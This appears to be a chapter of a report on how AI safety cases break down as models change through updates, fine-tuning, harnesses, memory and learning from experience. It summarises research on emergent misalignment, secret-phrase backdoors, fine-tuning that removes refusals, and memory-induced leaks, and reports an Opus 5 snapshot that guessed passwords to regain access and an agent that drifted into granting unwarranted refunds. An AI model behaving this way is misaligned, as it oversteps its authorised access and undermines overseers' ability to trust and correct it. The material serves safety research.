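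The choice of snapshot mattered less for assessing AI research ability, because the tests had stopped being useful. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of the tasks, and passing a test cannot show that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic relied instead on its staff's experience with Opus 5, which did not seem close to replacing them, and on internal measures that showed no sustained doubling in the pace of its research due to AI. thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 5* that this amounts to going on "vibes". Daily use covers far more kinds of work than a set of short tasks, but outsiders can't reproduce the evidence it provides, and Anthropic can gather that evidence only after putting the model to work.

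### Telling two versions apart

The UK's AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved snapshots, of Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to attack from start to finish. The checkpoints had different weights but the same name. The older one completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one in 6 of 10.

It would be easy to conclude that the newer checkpoint is twice as good, but the numbers are too small. Suppose that the two checkpoints are equally capable, and that the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. The chance that exactly *k* of the nine went to the older checkpoint is

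C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) / C(20, 9),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Adding up the cases at least as uneven as the real one, with *k* no more than 3 or no less than 6, gives about 0.37. This is Fisher's exact test. A gap of this size or larger, in one direction or the other, would appear in more than a third of such experiments even if the update had changed nothing.

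The result isn't evidence that the two checkpoints have equal success rates, either. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and from about 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need around 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

This uncertainty hardly matters for some claims. The first success was enough to disprove any claim that Mythos Preview could not complete the range. The number of attempts matters much more for a claim that an update has left the risk unchanged, because a small test will rarely find a difference even if there is one.

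Even a large difference between versions can be hard to interpret. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They found, among other changes, that the share of programming answers that would run exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped even correct code from running as written.

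The criticism is right about what the study showed, but a change in behaviour can still break a product. Software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have failed. The distinction between behaviour and capability does matter for dangerous capabilities, because a new version that stops giving useful answers about hacking may still have the skill, and a different prompt may bring it out.

### Whether it is enough to fix and test each release

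A defender of the fixed-model approach can accept these examples and reply that every release is still a fixed version. The developer tests it before launch, and a business can pin it by requesting a dated version through the API instead of a general name that switches to the newest model. When a new version arrives, the business tests it and switches if it passes. On this view, frequent updates mean more work, but the logic of the safety case is the same as for a stop-sign detector.

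This is a strong defence, and the GPT-4o episode partly supports it. OpenAI could undo the update within about a day because it still had the old version and knew from experience how it behaved. Testing before release can also stop a bad version from reaching the public. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

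Pinning, however, fixes only the weights. The provider can still change the safeguards and serving software around them. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity safeguards to block more than necessary while it works on reducing false alarms. Customers can therefore expect the model to start accepting requests that it blocked at launch. Pinning a version doesn't prevent such changes, and customers have little reason to want it to, because the provider also needs to be able to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities quickly.

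A pinned version also lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. Suppose a hospital supplier needs 90 days to re-test its sepsis product on a new model. If it had started with Opus 5 on the day of release, Opus 5.5 would have come out a month before it finished. The supplier can skip some releases, but it needs the provider to announce the old version's retirement at least 90 days ahead, when a replacement is already available. Otherwise it must switch to a model it has not finished testing or withdraw the product.

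Testing every release is also less reassuring if the tests lose their value. Anthropic no longer relies on its AI research tasks, and it dropped one cybersecurity benchmark for Opus 5 because the best models could score close to the maximum. A developer can keep some tests useful for longer by keeping them secret. The protein and RNA sequences in two of Anthropic's biology tests are unpublished, so the answers are unlikely to be in models' training data. But even a secret test stops being useful once models can pass it, and developing a harder one may take longer than the two months between one Opus model and the next.

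The defence is weakest before release, because developers use models internally while still training and testing them. During internal use of Opus 5, an intermediate snapshot was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic considers occasional behaviour of this kind, aimed at finishing a task, to pose little risk of catastrophe. But a safety case that began at release would have left out this snapshot, because its weights were not the final ones Anthropic released.

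Anthropic's Risk Report addresses part of this gap. It covers unreleased models, including one called Model 2, and describes how Anthropic reviews a model before internal use. Like a safety case, it presents the argument about misalignment as a series of claims. One supporting claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the models covered. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

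Outside review of such a document also takes time. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but made no redactions. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

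## Fine-tuning by customers and users of open weights

A developer can test its own updates to a model before releasing them, but it may never see a version that someone else has fine-tuned. Its test reports describe the original model, while the harm may come from a derived model that it hasn't tested.

Outsiders can train a frontier model in two ways. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the result through the API without holding the weights. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and train them. A developer that runs a service can inspect the data, test the derived model and withdraw it, but one that publishes weights can do none of this and can't recall the published model.

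### Harmless training data and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a customer can weaken a model's safety training by accident. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The training data included Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

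| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of fully harmful answers rose from about 18 to about 105, so the score changed on at least 87 of the 330 requests. For requests of this kind, ε is therefore at least 0.26 in the bound *p*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 3/*n* + ε. No matter how many tests the parent had passed, they would have given almost no evidence of how the derived model handles harmful requests.

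Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the worst affected. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. Mixing in 250 to 1,000 examples of refusals reduced the Alpaca figure to between 20% and 22%, still about four times the parent model's rate.

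These models are from 2023, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The more lasting result is that a customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data can unintentionally remove the property that the developer's tests established.

### Emergent misalignment

The models in those experiments had become more willing to comply with harmful requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning could also make a model respond badly to innocent questions. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security holes and no warning about them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

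The original experiment had two controls. One used the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Because the second control used the same insecure code as the main experiment, Betley and colleagues suggested that the model was learning something about the intentions behind the answers.

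How often the model misbehaves depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was about 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and mentions a replication in an open model with 32 billion parameters.

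Incorrect training data in subjects other than code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not cause misalignment. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are harder to find in a customer's data. The OpenAI team also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers.

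### Which models it affects

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model separately on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds, then had it complete 240 sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

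Only the difference between the insecure and secure versions counted, because fine-tuning on secure code can also make a model somewhat worse. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both seeds. Three others showed it with one seed, and the smallest models hardly changed.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. The largest models account for most of this correlation, GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate, and large models share traits other than size. Models that behaved better before the fine-tuning also tended to worsen more. Both findings are reasons to test newer frontier models for the effect, since those models are likely to be large and well aligned at the start. But the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and we can't use the results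 to determine the rate of misalignment for a model that nobody has fine-tuned this way.

A model's resistance to one kind of data is also weak evidence that it will resist another. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same 240 sentences. This is partly unsurprising, because some of the sentences concern people's safety, and a model trained to be reckless about patients may simply be doing what it was trained to do.

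### Causes and repair

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

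Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, because that is an easy way to fit the data, and that character also behaves badly on other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination.

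Training on those web pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, although training on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) showed that text written by people can also cause it, using answers to chemistry questions from StackOverflow. Even the top-rated answers caused some misalignment, and the lowest-rated ones caused more. The two findings are consistent if the question-and-answer form matters more than who wrote the text. Vetter and colleagues changed both the form and the authorship, so their comparison can't show which matters more.

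Repairing a misaligned model can take little additional training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. With a similar amount of correct health advice, the rate was 0.5%. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* describes another method, which blocks selected internal directions during training. It cut misalignment about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another.

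Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping fine-tuning earlier. In five of the seven code fine-tuning runs that produced misalignment, they found a checkpoint that had at least 90% of the coding skill and no statistically significant misalignment. Customers of OpenAI's service couldn't select these checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the task performance.

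Early stopping does not always work. With the medical data, no run kept 90% of the task performance while avoiding misalignment on the 240 sentences. Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning schedules on risky financial advice, and found none with which the model learned the data equally well and behaved clearly better. Early stopping seems to help most when the task is very different from the behaviour the tests measure.

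All these repairs also need tests to show that they worked. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked them the usual questions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. They then added a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data. The rate rose to 25%, and a model trained on data with only 20% insecure code reached 22%.

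The trigger need not involve code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of poisonous fish recipes, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 still appeared aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were framed as class materials, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Extra training on good data worked better than dilution. After 10,000 harmless examples, the model trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 0.41% under the coding prompt and close to zero without it. That is a large improvement, but testing with only the standard questions would have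 missed most of the remaining misalignment.

### Ten thousand derived models

Low failure rates are less comforting when a model has many descendants. Suppose customers fine-tune a model 10,000 times, and each derived model has an independent 0.1% chance of failing seriously. The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The chance that none of them fails is

0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.000045,

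or about 1 in 22,000, so at least one failure is almost certain.

For a 95% chance that none of the 10,000 derived models fails, each one's risk of failure would have to be about 1 in 195,000. By the rule of three, the developer would need to test about 585,000 derived models without a failure to demonstrate this, far more than exist. Sampling therefore cannot show that no derived model will fail. If the developer tests 300 at random and finds nothing wrong, it can claim at the 95% level that no more than about 1% are faulty, which could still mean 100 models.

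The failures may not be independent, because all the models have the same parent and many customers use the same public data. Suppose instead that 1,000 customers use one popular data set, which has a 1% chance of causing a serious failure in every model trained on it. The expected number of failures is still 10, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. A developer could go years without an incident and learn little about that risk.

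### What each safeguard can support

Developers have several ways to reduce the risk, but each supports a different claim.

| Safeguard | Where the developer can enforce it | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | Fine-tuning services | The data contained nothing that the screen recognises as harmful |
| Automatic tests of each derived model | Fine-tuning services | This model behaved acceptably on these prompts |
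| Limits on what training can change | Fine-tuning services | Training stayed within limits that preserve a stated property |
| Worst-case fine-tuning before release | Services and open weights | People with the assumed skills and budget are unlikely to give the model a particular dangerous capability |

Screening can stop customers from uploading openly harmful examples, but how well it works depends on the screen. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of 100 harmful requests, while GPT-4 flagged all 100. No screen of this kind would have flagged the Alpaca dataset, because it contains little harmful content. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes the broader point that harmless examples can pass screening entirely and still weaken a model's safety.

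Monitoring a model's internal activations may reveal misalignment earlier than behavioural tests do. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% incorrect examples. Their behavioural tests detected misalignment only when that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer that runs a fine-tuning service has access to the activations and could monitor them, although the feature is known to work only for the kind of misalignment the team was studying when they found it.

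Automatic tests of the derived model are the most direct replacement for the parent's lost evidence, because they examine the derived model itself. Suppose a test catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Out of 10,000 derived models, 10 of them faulty, it would flag about 109, of which about 9 would be faulty. It would miss one faulty model on average, and the chance of missing at least one would be about 65%.

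The choice of prompts matters more than their number. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, warns that a single safety benchmark is an unreliable summary. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only 5 of 15 affected cases showed both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so either test alone would have missed some. The results on hidden triggers suggest that a service should also write test prompts that resemble the customer's own data. Such prompts will not reliably catch a customer who hides harmful behavior on purpose. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave fully harmful answers to 4% of harmful requests in an ordinary audit, but to 63% when the requests contained a secret phrase.

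A fine-tuning service can limit training by capping the learning rate or the number of steps, or by restricting which weights may change. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes constraints on weights and activations, and evaluates them on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Such limits make failure less likely, but they don't rule it out unless someone has proved that they preserve the property in question. The locally invariant domains of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues would provide such a proof, but so far only for small networks.

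### Worst-case fine-tuning before an open release

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous others could make the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Under this approach, the developer tests the modified versions it is worried about as well as the original.

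*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like OpenAI's gpt-oss from scratch. Playing this role, the OpenAI team used its own reinforcement-learning methods to train the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The team did not release the resulting weights.

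The team compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On outside tests, it did about as well as o3. The extra cybersecurity training made little difference, and the model stayed below o3. None of the models completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area.

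This evidence can cover thousands of derived models at once. If the strongest version that a capable attacker could make is below the threshold, so are the versions that less capable people make. The weakness is that a search for dangerous capability gives only a lower bound on the strongest version's capability, while the safety claim needs an upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that their scaffolds were simple, and that further pretraining might have added more knowledge. They also worked with a near-final checkpoint, so their study relied slightly on the frozen-model assumption.

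Wallace and colleagues also examined how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near its level. OpenAI did not give those other models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. But relying on such comparisons for every release could let open models gradually become dangerous, so the researchers recommend considering absolute risk as well.

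Worst-case fine-tuning for capability does not test for the failures that fine-tuning can cause by accident. The gpt-oss study provides evidence about whether an expert could turn the model into a serious biological or cyber threat, but not about whether a shop's customer-service version will still refuse to help with fraud, or whether a version trained on poor medical advice will behave well on other topics.

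### Who is responsible under EU rules

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties that include documentation and, for models with systemic risk, evaluation and risk reduction. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model does not usually become a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes one only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original.

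Freshfields, a law firm, explains that if the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, it should use a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other. The threshold is a proxy for whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that regulators will assess this case by case, and that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

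Fine-tuning of the kind that causes emergent misalignment comes nowhere near it. Take the imaginary model from Buhl and colleagues, with a trillion parameters and 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training, and fine-tune it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 3,000,000 = 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

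The threshold is 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nearly two million times higher. The amount of computation used is a reasonable measure of how much new capability someone has added to a model, but a poor guide to whether its safety training still works.

The Commission chose a high threshold to spare most developers a provider's duties. Those who exceed it need to document only the modification and its new training data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a developer who modifies a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

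The threshold does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that any later training by that provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. On this reading, OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o would all legally be the same model, although each had different weights. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

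Below the threshold, responsibility is divided. The original provider still has its duties for the parent model. If the parent has systemic risk, these include assessing risks from its use, even if the provider has published the weights. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that builds hiring software on a derived model will have to get the whole system through a conformity assessment. But if a company fine-tunes a model into a homework helper that falls outside the high-risk categories, the rules for general-purpose models do not require it to check whether the new version still refuses the requests its parent refused.

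## Changes during use through tools, memory and continual learning

A company can end up with an untested system without changing the model's weights. It might connect the model to new tools, give it longer to work on each answer, or let it keep notes from one job to the next. If the safety case identifies the system only by its weights, none of these counts as a change.

### Getting more from the same weights

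A model with web search can look up facts that it never learned in training, and a scaffold can help it through a long task by breaking the task into steps. Extra computation also helps, because the model can reason for longer or make several attempts. Suppose it solves a difficult problem in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92.

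Someone still has to pick out the right answer. That is easy if the task is to break into a computer, because it is clear whether an attempt worked, but much harder if the task is to diagnose a rare disease.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation *C* gets a certain score with the improvement, and a model without it would need an estimated *C*′ of training computation to get the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

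"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys techniques applied to models after their initial training, and expresses each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have the same effect. Prompting a model to reason step by step was equivalent to more than a ninefold increase on many benchmarks. An agent called LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase on a programming test, although it used about 80 times as much computation per answer. Neither technique changes the model's weights. Most of the surveyed techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, but several of them involved fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

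These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so users can't expect the same gain from asking them to. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results, which often gave only a lower bound, rather than running experiments, and they did not have high confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark also may not extend to others. A calculator that helps with arithmetic, for example, won't help with history. But they were right that cheap additions could improve a model as much as a lot of extra training, and that many people besides the developer could make them.

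### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with human players. People can solve all the games. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it each position and passes on its moves.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

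| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differed in what the model could remember during a game. In the Standard harness, the model kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue.

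OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly in the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained Sol's reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

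Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, so the increase doesn't show that the model improved. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The 37-percentage-point gap is not a general measure of how much the adapter adds, because it compares the two best scores, which come from different effort settings. At maximum effort the gap is 36 points, and at low effort it is about 80. The adapter's scores are also so close to the maximum that a harder test might show a different gap. The comparison changed retained reasoning and compaction together, so it can't separate their effects. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so the result doesn't show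 how much the adapter would help with a cyberattack or a biology experiment. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

The result is still a problem for arguments that a model is safe because it lacks some ability. If these games had tested a dangerous skill and the developer had set its limit at 50%, testing Astra at low effort in the Standard harness would have given a score of 17.5%, and the developer would have concluded that the model was well below the limit. A customer could have reached 98% by using features described in OpenAI's documentation. The customer would not have needed to spend more, because the run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800 and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,100.

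The effect extends beyond OpenAI's models. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. A developer that sells a model through an API can't test every harness its customers will use, because some haven't been built yet. This is one reason frontier safety cases include safety margins.

### Different safety cases for one set of weights

Safeguards can change a safety argument as much as a better harness can. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one set of weights. Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it can't argue that either product is safe because the model lacks that ability.

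The safety case for Fable 5.1 has to show that its safeguards will stop the public from getting this help. The relevant evidence includes tests of how often the safeguards block dangerous requests and how hard they are to bypass. That evidence has little bearing on Mythos 5.1 when a vetted life scientist uses it with those safeguards relaxed. The argument then depends on whether Anthropic vets people well and whether those people prevent others from using their access.

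A product called Claude Security also runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans a company's software for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for people to review. Anthropic offers it to all its enterprise customers. Part of its safety case would have to address how tightly the product confines users to that task.

These safety cases can use the same tests of the model's abilities, but each needs its own evidence about the safeguards. If Anthropic loosened a safeguard on Fable 5.1, it would have to revise Fable's safety case but would not have to measure the model's abilities again.

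### How saved notes change later behaviour

Compaction helps a model continue a single task, while memory carries information into later tasks. *When Memories Get Good* points out that the two are functionally the same, because in both the model writes compressed information for a later instance to use. Persistent memory has become a standard part of agents in commercial use, according to *DriftGuard* (2026).

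An agent with memory saves notes as text in a file or database. When a new task arrives, the agent's software finds the notes that look relevant and adds them to the prompt. The weights stay the same, but the notes change the model's input and may change its answer. A wrong note can affect every later task whose prompt includes it.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen without an attacker. An office assistant has read two emails about severance pay, one giving an employee £15,000 and the other a different employee £25,000. Its memory software combines them into a note that European staff get £15,000 to £25,000. A third employee then asks what to expect, and the assistant replies, "You will receive £20,000." Neither email supports that figure, and the company has not authorised it.

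*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term semantic drift for memories that become less accurate, mainly through repeated summarising. It also describes procedural drift, in which an agent saves a convoluted workaround for a simple task and keeps using it when a better method is available.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether ordinary memories make agents less safe by running an email agent on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Failures accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, and the emails became more sensitive over time, so counting failures could not isolate the memory's effect. Instead, the researchers saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests, without letting the agent save anything from the tests. They also ran every request with no memory. They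 attributed an unsafe answer to the memory only if the agent answered safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to a saved note.

Researchers tested eight memory designs in two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar's, each with about 4,000 interactions. The rate of unsafe answers caused by memory rose to between 30% and 50% with designs that searched widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with a design that favoured recent material. The trend remained when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so the amount of stored content mattered more than its order. They drew one set of requests from those that had caused failures in a pilot run, so these rates do not estimate how often agents fail in normal use. On a random set, the rates were lower but also rose.

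A test with an empty memory measures how the agent behaves on its first day of use. The results may be a poor guide to its behavior after several months, even if the customer has stayed on the same version of the model.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar trend in OpenClaw and SecLaw, two agents that run on the user's own computer and can read files and run commands. They planted fake passwords and filled the agents' memories with up to 20,000 tokens of routine conversation about software. They then gave each agent 20 ordinary programming tasks, in which it could retrieve and follow one of its own earlier notes. In all seven combinations of model and agent, leaks of the planted passwords became more common as the memory grew, even though the added conversations were harmless and unrelated to the tasks. With GPT-5.4, the leak rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw.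 That difference is only four tasks, too few to rank the two agents, but the consistent rise across combinations is harder to dismiss.

Harmless information about the user can also change how an agent works. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes to skim novels. When this user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, the agent sets the data check to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". The user may never notice, because people rarely inspect a tool's individual settings.

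Dabas and colleagues wrote 105 such scenarios and tested eight models on them. Irrelevant memories about the user's personality moved between 38% and 83% of the critical settings to a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The scenarios were a deliberate worst case, because an automated process had revised each one several times to maximize the effect on one of the models. The researchers then swapped memories between scenarios so that the memories no longer shared any wording with the task. The effect was still 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4.

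Memory software can make the problem worse by removing context when it saves a note. It might save a preference for cheap holidays as a general instruction to choose the cheapest option, and the model then has no information limiting that instruction to holidays.

### Agents that learn from experience

Some agents save lessons from their own work as well as facts about their users. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents become less safe as they improve. In one experiment, a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software bugs three times and saved the strategies it found useful. The researchers gave it harmful programming requests before and after this work.

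| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining quarter of cases, the experienced agent neither refused nor succeeded. Its weights had not changed, and it had learned its strategies from ordinary repair work. Shao and colleagues suggest it relied too heavily on its past experience. When they told it to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

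In another experiment, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had given a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds earn high ratings.

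This was one simulated history with ten test requests, so we can't infer from it how common such failures are. It does illustrate a problem with testing at fixed intervals, because the agent showed no sign of trouble in five rounds of testing before a single good review changed its behaviour.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories in which a bad habit had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven models. In one, a medical assistant had often received good feedback for reassuring people and suggesting deep breathing, and it gave the same response to someone who had been shot. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 71.8% of the time with the histories and never without them. Because the histories were meant to mislead, this is evidence that models can follow a bad precedent, but not that agents usually acquire one.

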